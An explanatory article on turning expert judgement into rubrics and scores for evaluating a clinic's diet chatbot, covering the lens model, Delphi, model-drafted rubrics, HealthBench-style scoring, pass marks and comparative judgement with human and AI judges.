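Weights that accurately capture experts' judgement may still predict the real outcome poorly. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts agreed substantially with one another, and a model of the typical expert closely matched their ratings. But the model's ratings correlated only weakly with the actual yield, and its weights showed that the experts had relied too much on the length of the ear.

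### When a model of the expert outdoes the expert

The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave researchers a way of separating these possibilities. In his *lens model*, a person cannot observe the truth directly and has to judge it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. As *Determinants of linear judgment* explains, both the judgement and the actual outcome can be related to the cues. One regression predicts the judge's ratings from the cues, and another predicts the outcome from the same cues. An equation then breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

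rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome.
- Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the judge. It falls when the judge is inconsistent.
- G measures how closely the predictions of the two regressions match. A judge with sensible weights has a high G.
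- C measures what the judge gets right that no weighted sum captures, such as a telling combination of cues.

If a regression model fitted to the judge's own judgements replaces the judge, its accuracy is G × Rₑ. This removes the inconsistency reflected in Rₛ, but also any special insight reflected in C. The model is more accurate than the judge if removing the inconsistency helps more than losing the insight hurts.

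In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists believed such profiles had to be read as a whole, which should have favoured them over a weighted sum. For the typical judge, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy was 0.28, of which about 0.24 came from the weighted cues and a little under 0.05 from everything else. According to Dawes, 26 of the 29 psychologists did worse than the models built from their own judgements.

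This finding is striking, but the gain is small. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists helped more, giving an accuracy of 0.35, and a simple formula derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their models did (74% correct against 72%). When Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and reanalysed the data, most of the models beat the officers.

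Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did. This is a reason for the clinic to have dietitians rate each quality of an answer separately and to combine the ratings with a fixed rule.

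The exact weights in that rule may matter less than expected. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated 0.19 with the ratings that staff gave them years later, although this comparison covered only 23 students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48 with the later ratings. In an earlier paper, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes argued that even random weights can do better than real judges, provided that the cues all point in the right direction. If many sets of weights predict about equally well, a policy-capturing model that closely fits the dietitian's ratings is only weak evidence that she uses those particular weights.

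Goldberg and Dawes could check judges against a diagnosis or a later result. The clinic has no such check for most answers, so it can know that a model of a dietitian is more consistent than she is, but not that it is more accurate. The model would remove her lapses when tired but keep any mistaken belief she holds. It is safer to use the model to find answers where its prediction is far from her rating, and ask her to read them again. Some of the gaps will be slips, and others will come from something she noticed that is not yet among the model's features.

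### Combining several experts

Three dietitians who each go through these exercises will produce three different lists. If they meet to agree on one, the most senior or most talkative may decide what goes on it. The *Delphi* method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for forecasting, replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

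Anonymity makes the experts weigh a reason without knowing whose it is, and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Repeated rounds spread information that only some of the experts had. Suppose the dietitians rate, from 1 to 9, whether answers should include calorie counts, and their ratings are 8, 7 and 2. The summary includes the reason for the low rating, which is that counting calories can make an eating disorder worse. In the next round the ratings are 5, 4 and 2, and someone proposes giving the counts only when a user asks. The process produces a list of criteria, with a record of how much support each one had and why.

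People may move towards the middle from round to round merely to finish, so the facilitator should be suspicious if ratings converge but nobody has offered a new reason. Delphi also takes weeks, and three colleagues will easily recognise each other's opinions. The clinic could get real anonymity by inviting dietitians from other clinics, who might also question local habits.

The *nominal group technique* achieves some of this in one meeting. Everyone first writes down ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, discuss what each idea means, and rank or rate the ideas privately. The silent start keeps the first speaker from setting the agenda, and the private vote protects people who disagree. But everyone knows who proposed what, so seniority can still influence the discussion. The technique is probably the more practical choice for three dietitians with an hour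 to spare.

Either method works best on material that the experts have already produced individually. In Goldberg's study, the average judgement of 29 psychologists was more accurate than the typical psychologist's because their separate errors partly cancelled out. Errors that people pick up from each other in discussion do not cancel. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues developed training for nurses on recognising sepsis, using the critical decision method to draw out experts' cues and decisions and Delphi to reach consensus.

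### Turning comments into criteria with a language model

Professionals who grade outputs often leave comments, such as "too vague about portions" or "would frighten a new patient". Grouping hundreds of these into criteria is slow by hand, but a language model can do it in minutes. *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, by Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri, describes how their team does this at Amazon for a system that writes workplace training material. The team interviews experts and collects their past feedback, preferably with the reason for each complaint and a suggested rewrite. For each theme in the feedback, a model drafts a metric with a definition, a scoring scale, examples of different levels of quality and a standard for checking that the metric works. A judge model then applies the metric, and experts score some of the same material without seeing the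 judge's scores. Where the scores differ, the team examines the experts' reasoning and revises the definition, the scale or the judge's instructions.

Choma and colleagues' test used 13 pieces of content and 60 expert ratings. The judge model was slightly more generous than the experts, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.31, or 0.37 when only rank order counted. At 0.31, the judge's scores account for about a tenth of the variation in the experts' scores. The team also reports 0.94 on one variant of another agreement statistic, for certain metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Sixty ratings of 13 items are much weaker evidence than ratings of 60 different items. This was the first round of calibration, and the team expected later rounds to improve the figures. So far, the test shows that the process can run from start to finish, but not that it captures what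 the experts know.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger test. Its method is close to policy capturing, with a language model as the analyst. The model proposes criteria and turns them into 17 automatic graders. The software selects the most relevant measures from these and 48 existing metrics, and a regression weights them to match fewer than 100 human ratings. The regression is a type designed for many overlapping features and few cases, since ordinary regression would need far more ratings.

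The team measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For product descriptions, one model reached 0.38 with this method, compared with 0.27 when it graded using the instructions given to human raters. For travel plans, the result depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the new metrics were unrelated to the human ratings (−0.03), while plain grading reached 0.20, though the uncertainty was large. Both models are well behind current ones. The team also tested the metrics on altered outputs, much like the pairs that differ in one respect. A good metric should score a deliberately worsened output lower and a reworded one about the same. The clinic could run this check on any criterion a model drafts.

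Comments attached to particular passages contain more detail than overall ratings. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model draft a rubric from such comments and then use it to predict what a reviewer would write about a given passage. A judge model compared each prediction with the real comment, and another step revised the criteria that had led to poor predictions. After up to ten rounds, the team tested the rubric on documents not used to write it. Across nine tasks, the average match between predicted and real comments rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after revision. Showing the model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric gave 3.97.

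Most of that gain comes from tasks with artificial comments. In seven of the nine tasks, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so the method was recovering criteria that someone had already put into words. On one such task, in cybersecurity, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. The two tasks with real comments are a better guide to tacit judgement, and their scores improved much less, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for student essays. The change for proposals was within the variation between runs. The model was given the passages that reviewers had commented on, so the test did not cover the skill of noticing where something is wrong. A model also did all the grading.

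A rubric drafted from comments also has their gaps. Reviewers comment on what irritates or alarms them and seldom on what is fine, and no comment records a fault they all missed. The dietitians would have to read the draft as critically as they read the chatbot's answers. They could also test it by setting aside a fifth of the commented answers and having a model draft criteria from the rest. A dietitian, not another model, would then check how many of the problems in the reserved comments the draft criteria cover.

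## How does expert judgement become a rubric and a score?

One of the dietitians comments on the toast answer: "He needs juice, not toast. It never tells him to test again or when to get help, and it's far too cheerful." Her colleagues know what she means, but a grader would struggle to judge the next 200 answers by this remark, because it contains four complaints without the facts behind them or their order of importance.

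### Writing criteria that other people can apply

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had native speakers write rubrics for questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Most of the rules they gave the writers would suit any field. Each criterion should cover one thing, because a grader has no correct answer to give when only half of a compound criterion is true. It should also contain the facts a grader needs, so "Mentions the capital of Canada" should become "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa".

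An engineer at the clinic might rewrite the dietitian's remark like this:

| Part of the remark | Criterion, for users who report a reading below 4.0 |
|---|---|
| "He needs juice, not toast" | Tells the user to take fast-acting sugar, such as fruit juice or glucose tablets, before any other food |
| "never tells him to test again" | Tells the user to test again after 10 to 15 minutes |
| "or when to get help" | Tells the user to get emergency help if the sugar does not work |
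| "far too cheerful" | Gives the instruction before any praise or reassurance |

The criterion on tone is only a guess at what bothered the expert. An answer could give the instruction first and still sound too cheerful, so she has to check the wording herself.

Criteria should not overlap. If a rubric awards 8 points for recommending sugar and deducts 8 for failing to recommend it, an answer that omits sugar scores 16 points lower than one that includes it, which may not be intended.

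Examples help with borderline cases. "Have something sweet" should fail the first criterion, because it could mean chocolate, which is too fatty to work quickly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a finding that representative examples increased agreement between human and automated graders, while too much complexity reduced it.

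Long lists take more work to apply and review, so some criteria should go. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) leaves out basic requirements that any existing model would meet, because these cannot separate good answers from better ones. That makes sense for ranking models, but a clinic that monitors one chatbot should keep the rule on low readings even if every answer has met it for a year, because the clinic needs to know at once if an answer breaks it.

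Abdoli and colleagues had their experts write the positive criteria from their own ideal answer, before any of the tested models had run. The experts then added negative criteria for errors they found in each answer. This order limits criteria drift and still catches errors that nobody foresaw. But two systems are no longer scored against the same criteria, so a clinic comparing two versions of its chatbot would have to check the answers of both against every added negative criterion.

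### Overall grades, checklists and levels

A grader can also skip the list and give each answer one overall grade. Teachers call this *holistic* grading, as opposed to *analytic* grading, which scores several qualities separately. Chen and colleagues add a third type, *atomic* rubrics, which break quality down into yes/no statements like those in the table.

Yes/no criteria seem to produce more consistent grades. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared automated grading of health advice with the grades of six medical experts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.43 when the automated grader gave holistic scores based on general principles and 0.79 when it used a tree of yes/no criteria. The two methods also asked about different things, so the improvement can't be attributed to the format alone.

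Graded levels give partial credit, but they need a description of every level, and the totals can mislead. In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), a tool that gives feedback on writing, each criterion has a percentage weight and a level, for example from 1 to 5. A text with levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 on criteria weighted 25, 20, 30 and 25 gets

(25 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 3) ÷ 5 = 56 out of 100.

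A text rated at the lowest level on every criterion still scores 20 points. Someone who doesn't know this will think a text with that score has some merit.

The dietitians could often replace a rating scale with several yes/no criteria. Instead of rating "clarity about portions" from 1 to 5, they could ask whether the answer gives an amount for each food and whether the patient could measure that amount without kitchen scales.

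Breaking quality into separate criteria can make grading worse. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which, on tasks where completeness was important, judge models that graded holistically with a detailed rubric did better than those that graded criterion by criterion. A grader who checks one small statement at a time may not notice that something large is missing, which fits Polanyi's view of parts and wholes. The clinic can guard against this with little extra work by having the dietitian also give each answer an overall grade. If she dislikes an answer that meets every criterion, the list of criteria is probably missing something.

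### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, applies yes/no criteria on a large scale. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good answer does, or negative points if it describes an error.

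A judge model decides separately for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, gives the scoring rule:

score = points of all the criteria that the answer meets ÷ sum of all the positive points

Suppose the dietitians give the following points for questions from users with a low reading:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to take fast-acting sugar before any other food | +8 |
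| Tells the user to test again after 10 to 15 minutes | +4 |
| Tells the user to get emergency help if the sugar does not work | +6 |
| Advises extra insulin to cover the sugar | −9 |

The positive points add up to 18. An answer that recommends sugar and a second test but leaves out emergency help scores (8 + 4) ÷ 18 = 0.67. If it also advises extra insulin, which would push the user's blood sugar back down, it scores (8 + 4 − 9) ÷ 18 = 0.17. The divisor excludes the negative points, so a perfect answer scores 1. An answer that only recommends extra insulin scores −0.5.

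This scoring can give the higher score to an answer that no dietitian would prefer. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also advises extra insulin scores 9 ÷ 18 = 0.50, while an answer that only tells the user to drink some juice scores 8 ÷ 18 = 0.44.

The same thing can happen with the real rubrics. Dhole reproduces one for a woman in labour at a small rural health post, who asks what to do if there are complications. It has nine positive criteria worth 75 points in total and five negative ones worth −10 each. One negative criterion is advising someone to pull hard on the baby's head when the shoulders are stuck. An answer could make this error, meet all nine positive criteria and still score (75 − 10) ÷ 75 = 0.87.

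This rubric has other flaws that the rules above would have caught. Two criteria give 10 points each for arranging a transfer to a better-equipped facility, and a third takes away 10 if the answer fails to advise preparing for one. Another gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, while a negative criterion penalises light pressure on the abdomen. Physicians wrote all of these criteria, and Tkachenko and colleagues found similar problems in another expert-written benchmark. They dropped its chemistry tasks because some criteria were vague and others required inconsistent levels of numerical precision.

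The number of criteria also affects how much each quality counts. If the dietitians add six criteria on wording at 2 points each, wording is worth 12 points and the sugar is worth 8, though nobody decided that wording mattered more. They can avoid this by first dividing 100 points among broad qualities such as safety, accuracy and wording, then dividing each quality's points among its criteria.

### Failures that no other merit can offset

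Raising the penalty for insulin from −9 to −50 would put the dangerous answer below the others, but it would also let a few such answers dominate the monthly average. It is simpler to make some criteria mandatory, as with the regression weights. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, does this for 223 professional tasks, such as assessing a takeover offer. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. Otherwise its score is

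0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have criteria met + 0.25 × share of ideal criteria met.

In one task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven colleagues to quit. According to the files, he once sued an employer for wrongful termination. A conventional plan might include the goal of taking part in code reviews. If he doesn't meet it, he can argue in court that his colleagues refused to cooperate. Maloo worked backwards from arguments like this and wrote a mandatory criterion to prevent each one, since a single weak goal could lose the case. Every leading model tested wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

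Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models, met every mandatory criterion 27.9% of the time across all tasks. When it did, its average score was 83%. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so ordinary averaging would have given many of them a respectable score.

Grading mistakes matter more on mandatory criteria, because a single one can fail a flawless answer. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 23% of flawless answers with five mandatory criteria (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 46% with twelve. The dietitians should therefore keep the mandatory list short and have a second person check every zero. Taking sugar first and not advising extra insulin clearly belong on the list, but tone doesn't, even if it annoys the dietitians.

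A zero also doesn't show how bad an answer was. An answer that suggests toast with peanut butter might get the same score as one that omits a warning about insulin. The clinic should report the share of answers that failed a mandatory criterion separately from the average score of the rest, since an engineer would respond differently to a change in each.

### One list for everything or a list for each case

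The physicians behind HealthBench wrote most of their criteria to apply to only one conversation each. Dhole tested whether this specificity helps by having several versions of the open model Qwen choose between a physician's answer and a worse one. The models used either no rubric, five general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, a few dozen criteria shared by similar conversations, or the criteria written for that conversation. The conversation-specific criteria worked best. With the general ones, both answers often passed and tied.

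The test probably makes case-specific rubrics look better than they are. A model wrote the worse answers to satisfy criteria taken from unrelated conversations, so they would tend to miss what mattered in the conversation being scored. A chatbot's real mistakes are usually on topic, and the toast answer would pass many criteria written for snack questions.

There is also a mathematical argument for varying the criteria. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that the list completely fails to predict. But the clinic only needs a list that works for its own standard and its own patients' questions, and the proof does not rule out such a list.

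The clinic can't write a separate list for each of 10,000 unpredictable answers a month. For its monthly sample it needs a general list with conditions, such as "if the user reports a reading below 4.0" or "if the user plans to miss a meal". It could also choose 50 typical questions and write a rubric for each. The engineers would put these questions to every new version of the chatbot before release, so each rubric would be used many times.

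### What expert rubrics cost, and how to test them

Writing even 50 rubrics could take a long time. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports, took over 2,800 hours of human work to produce about 2,600 criteria, or more than an hour per criterion, according to Chen and colleagues. ExpertLongBench, a benchmark of long professional documents, took experts more than ten hours per task. At an hour per criterion and five criteria per question, the clinic's 50 rubrics would take 250 hours. Short answers about food should need far less, but the work would still take a noticeable amount of the dietitians' time.

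For PRBench, 182 legal and financial professionals wrote over 19,000 rubric criteria. ProfBench used 38 experts and barred them from using language models, out of concern that a model would favour itself if it graded by criteria it had written.

*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) has 1,346 tasks in fields such as law, education and finance. An expert supplied each task from their own work along with a reference answer, and a language model drafted a rubric from both. An expert then rewrote the draft as true/false checkpoints, mostly 15 to 40 per task, and weighted each from 1 to 10. At least one more expert in the field reviewed every rubric. The score is the weight of the checkpoints met divided by the total weight, with no negative points. The best model scored 66%.

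A review can show that criteria are clear and correct, but not that they reflect what the expert values. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested whether rubrics matched clinicians' preferences. Their system, Hyperscribe, listens to medical appointments and updates the patient's record. For each of 823 cases, a clinician compared three to five versions of the resulting note, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. Using the rubric, a language model scored both notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

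Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The rest, nearly half, failed because an automated grader using them did not reproduce a choice between the best and worst notes in a small set. The grader may have caused some of these failures, but either way the clinic would want to know that a rubric had failed before relying on it.

Among the 1,646 rubrics the team used, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 83 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team had already discarded the rubrics without a gap. A fairer test would use notes that the clinician had ranked but that nobody had used to write or accept the rubric. With ten answers, the dietitians could rank five before writing the rubric and keep the other five to check it.

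### Rubrics drafted by models

Shah and colleagues also had a language model write a rubric for each case, at about a thousandth of the cost. They compared the rubrics by using each one to rank ten notes on the same case. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the ranking from the model's. For later versions, Kendall's tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's, slightly above the 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics.

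Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, attribute this result partly to better model-written rubrics and partly to improvement in Hyperscribe's notes. The notes had improved so much that the median scored about 95%, and small differences between good notes are hard to rank consistently. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model had learned to think like a clinician.

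Other results are less encouraging. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one had some misleading surface appeal. Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written criteria with human ones made judge models 27% more accurate on average. They say the models' criteria favoured format and length and neglected unstated requirements such as safety. A poor rubric can be worse than none. In another study Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a carelessly generated one. GPT-4o is an old model, but adding criteria can presumably mislead newer ones too.

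In Rubricon, a more careful method, GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric might let through, and finally removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one. This last step relies on the strong model's answers being better. If a newer chatbot behaved dangerously in a way that an older one did not, the method might delete the criterion that exposed the problem.

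Tkachenko and colleagues compared how generated rubrics and expert rubrics ranked answers from eight models. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.43 over four benchmarks and 0.39 on HealthBench. Among RubricBench pairs with a clear difference in score, the generated rubrics favoured the answer that people preferred 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that two experts' rubrics would not agree perfectly either, so the correlations somewhat understate the quality of the generated rubrics. Even so, Tkachenko and colleagues, who designed the method, recommend that experts always review its rubrics.

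The labour example shows what such a review might find. Qwen3-14B, a small model given no examples to follow, wrote ten criteria for that conversation. They were sensible but generic, and five of them subtracted points for good behaviour. For example, the model assigned −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so under HealthBench's rule an answer that avoids this suggestion loses 5 points. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that met all ten criteria would score 0. A negative criterion has to describe the error itself, such as "suggests managing complications at home".

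When Dhole gave the same model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations as examples, the correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from physicians' own rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The new rubrics were more specific but also more repetitive. This suggests that the clinic's dietitians should write perhaps twenty rubrics by hand and have a model draft the rest, using the most similar ones as examples. They should also write a short ideal answer to each question first, as the *Xpertbench* experts did, so that the draft is based on their knowledge rather than the chatbot's.

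A model can also review a rubric that a person has written. *iRULER* scores a draft against a rubric for rubrics and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, this produced better rubrics than written feedback from a language model, although a language model also did the scoring. It could help the dietitians find overlaps and vague wording, but it can't determine whether 15 minutes is the right time to wait before testing again.

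### Where to set the pass mark

A score of 0.67 does not by itself show whether an answer was good enough. In Dhole's test, physicians' own answers to 300 HealthBench conversations averaged only 0.37 on physicians' rubrics. A small model graded the answers, which may have affected the average, but Tkachenko and colleagues also found that these answers do not score highly. A rubric can list everything a physician might want in an answer, but a sensible physician would leave much of it out. If the clinic set its threshold at 0.70 because that resembles an exam pass mark, its own dietitians might fall below it.

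Many bodies that license doctors and nurses set exam pass marks using a method that the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on what a barely qualified candidate would be like. Each expert then estimates, for every question, the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that expert expects the candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of these sums across the panel.

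The dietitians could imagine a newly qualified colleague whose advice they would only just accept, and estimate how likely she is to meet each criterion for a low reading:

| Criterion | Points | Dietitian A | Dietitian B | Dietitian C | Average | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar first | +8 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 7.6 |
| Test again | +4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
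| Emergency help | +6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Extra insulin | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected total is 13 points, so the pass mark is 13 ÷ 18 = 0.72. The answer that scored 0.67 would fail.

That result should not count for much on its own. The pass mark is the average score of a barely acceptable dietitian, who could easily score below it on any one question. These differences even out over a whole exam, so the clinic should compare the mark with the chatbot's average over many questions and use the mandatory criteria to reject individual answers.

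The main objection to Angoff's method is that experts are bad at estimating these probabilities. Impara and Plake tested this in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998) by asking 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each question of a science test. The predictions were not very accurate for the class as a whole and were worse for borderline pupils, the group that matters for a pass mark. The dietitians would have less to go on than these teachers, who knew their pupils, because they would be making estimates about an imaginary colleague.

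Averaging several experts' estimates does not remove a shared tendency to expect too much or too little, so many panels revise their estimates after seeing how real candidates did. This is risky for a chatbot, because the dietitians might lower the mark to whatever the chatbot currently achieves. Results from human dietitians answering the same questions would be a better guide.

Another approach is for the dietitians to read perhaps 60 real answers without seeing their scores and sort them into acceptable, borderline and unacceptable. The median score of the borderline answers becomes the pass mark. This takes more reading, but judging an answer is much closer to their normal work than estimating a probability. The sorting also tests the rubric. If the borderline answers have scores ranging from 0.2 to 0.9, the dietitians are judging by something the rubric leaves out, and they should fix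 the rubric before setting a pass mark.

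## When is it better to compare outputs than to score them?

A pass mark can show that an answer is good enough, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two good answers. Suppose an engineer at the clinic has built a new version of the diet chatbot, and the old and new versions both average about 0.9 on the rubric. The engineer asks both versions the same 80 questions. For each question, a dietitian reads the two answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote which, and picks the better one. This is called a *pairwise comparison*, and it doesn't require her to say how good either answer is.

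### Why comparing is steadier than rating

A dietitian who scores an answer 7 out of 10 needs some idea of what a 7 looks like. Her colleague may be stricter, and her own standard may shift during a long afternoon. If she compares two answers instead, her strictness affects both equally and cancels out. She can also use tacit knowledge that isn't in the rubric.

No More Marking, a company that runs assessments of pupils' writing for schools, illustrates the difference with an online game. The company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that most people get fewer than half the answers right when they judge eight shades of purple one at a time, and all of them right when they compare shades. A reader objected that nobody has spent years scoring shades of purple, whereas an experienced teacher has strong standards for writing. The game probably does exaggerate how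 much comparison helps experts.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory in the 1920s. He assumed that the same thing makes a slightly different impression each time a person judges it, and that people choose whichever of two things makes the stronger impression at the time. The better of two answers then wins nearly every time if they are far apart in quality, but the choice often flips if they are close. The share of wins therefore indicates how far apart they are.

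### From wins to a scale

Most researchers now calculate the distance with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a quality value θ:

P(A beats B) = e^(θA − θB) ÷ (1 + e^(θA − θB))

The difference θA − θB is therefore the natural logarithm of A's wins divided by B's wins. If the dietitian prefers the new version (A) for 60 of the 80 questions and the old one (B) for 20, the ratio is 3 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. With 80 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, which corresponds to A winning between 64% and 83% of comparisons. This dietitian clearly prefers A, but her colleagues might not.

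The model can also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If B beats a third version, C, twice as often as it loses, B is ln 2, or 0.69, above C. A is then 1.79 above C and should beat it six times out of seven. If the dietitian finds A and C about equal, a single scale doesn't fit her preferences. Perhaps A gives better explanations and C better recipes. When there are many items, software finds the values that make all the recorded choices most likely.

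### What schools have learned

In education the method is called *comparative judgement*. Teachers compare pairs of essays, and the model turns their choices into a score for each essay. Researchers usually report a figure called scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) ÷ variance of the scores

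*Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which this figure ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme.

Some of the highest reliability figures are inflated. To save time, some software uses adaptive pairing, which matches essays that seem close in quality so far. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners, so few later comparisons test whether it belongs among them. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports a simulation in which random choices produced reliabilities above 0.8. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found the same problem with real English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97, but the figure was 0.82 when judges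 compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing reached only 0.70, yet its scores matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better. No More Marking stopped investigating adaptive pairing because of such concerns, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024).

A more direct test of reliability is to split the judges into two groups at random and correlate the groups' scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, three-quarters of them from education. The median reliability was 0.91 by the usual measure and 0.79 by the split-group test. Each group has only half the data, and a standard correction for this raises 0.79 to about 0.88, so the method seems fairly reliable when the pairing isn't adaptive. But comparing cannot make people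 agree when their tastes differ. In three of the studies, members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item.

Kinnear and colleagues conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Crompvoets and colleagues (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, recommended 41, based on simulations. Even at ten per answer, ranking the clinic's monthly sample of 200 answers would take at least 1,000 comparisons. At two minutes each, that is more than 33 hours, compared with ten hours for grading the same answers with the rubric.

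In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) asked whether the benefit comes from comparing at all. They took 150 exam essays that examiners had both compared and marked, and checked how well each set of scores matched the pupils' results in English literature.

| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with literature results |
|---|---|---|
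| One mark | 7 minutes | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner's strictness | 7 minutes | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 14 minutes | 0.62 |
| About 13 random comparisons | 23 minutes | 0.61 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 minutes | 0.74 |

They then replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, in which the winner was the essay that a given examiner had marked higher. These artificial comparisons did at least as well as the real ones (0.65). Seeing two essays side by side apparently didn't improve the examiners' judgement. The benefit came from collecting many judgements of each essay and combining them statistically, which an organisation can also do with ordinary marks.

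This was one study of one kind of essay, and the marking times are rough estimates from a questionnaire. No More Marking cites research by England's exams regulator in which comparison was as accurate as double marking and took half the time. Speed depends heavily on the material. Judges in Benton and Gallacher's study took 3.5 minutes per pair, whereas No More Marking's *Rapid, Reliable Essay Marking with AI-Enhanced Comparative Judgement* gives 27 to 34 seconds. Reading two 500-word essays in half a minute would require a speed of 2,000 words a minute, so the teachers judging that quickly must be reading shorter pieces, skimming, or remembering essays from earlier pairs.

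### Adding AI judges

No More Marking first asked language models to mark each piece of writing separately, but the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. Asking them to compare two pieces worked much better. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces from 177 secondary schools in the UK. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment* that two teachers agree about 85% of the time.

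Most of the disagreements were small. Half involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved gaps of more than 80 points. The company says all of the very large disagreements so far were due to human error, often because bad handwriting put a teacher off. It now recommends that AI judges make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%, so that a person still sees every piece twice.

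These results are impressive, but the company sells the service and decided for itself who had made each error. Christodoulou and Wheadon also point out that judges can agree for a bad reason, for example if they all reward length. They had looked for ways to trick the AI judges and found none, but had not yet run systematic tests. The results may not carry over to AI judges in other professions, since a school essay rarely contains advice that could injure someone.

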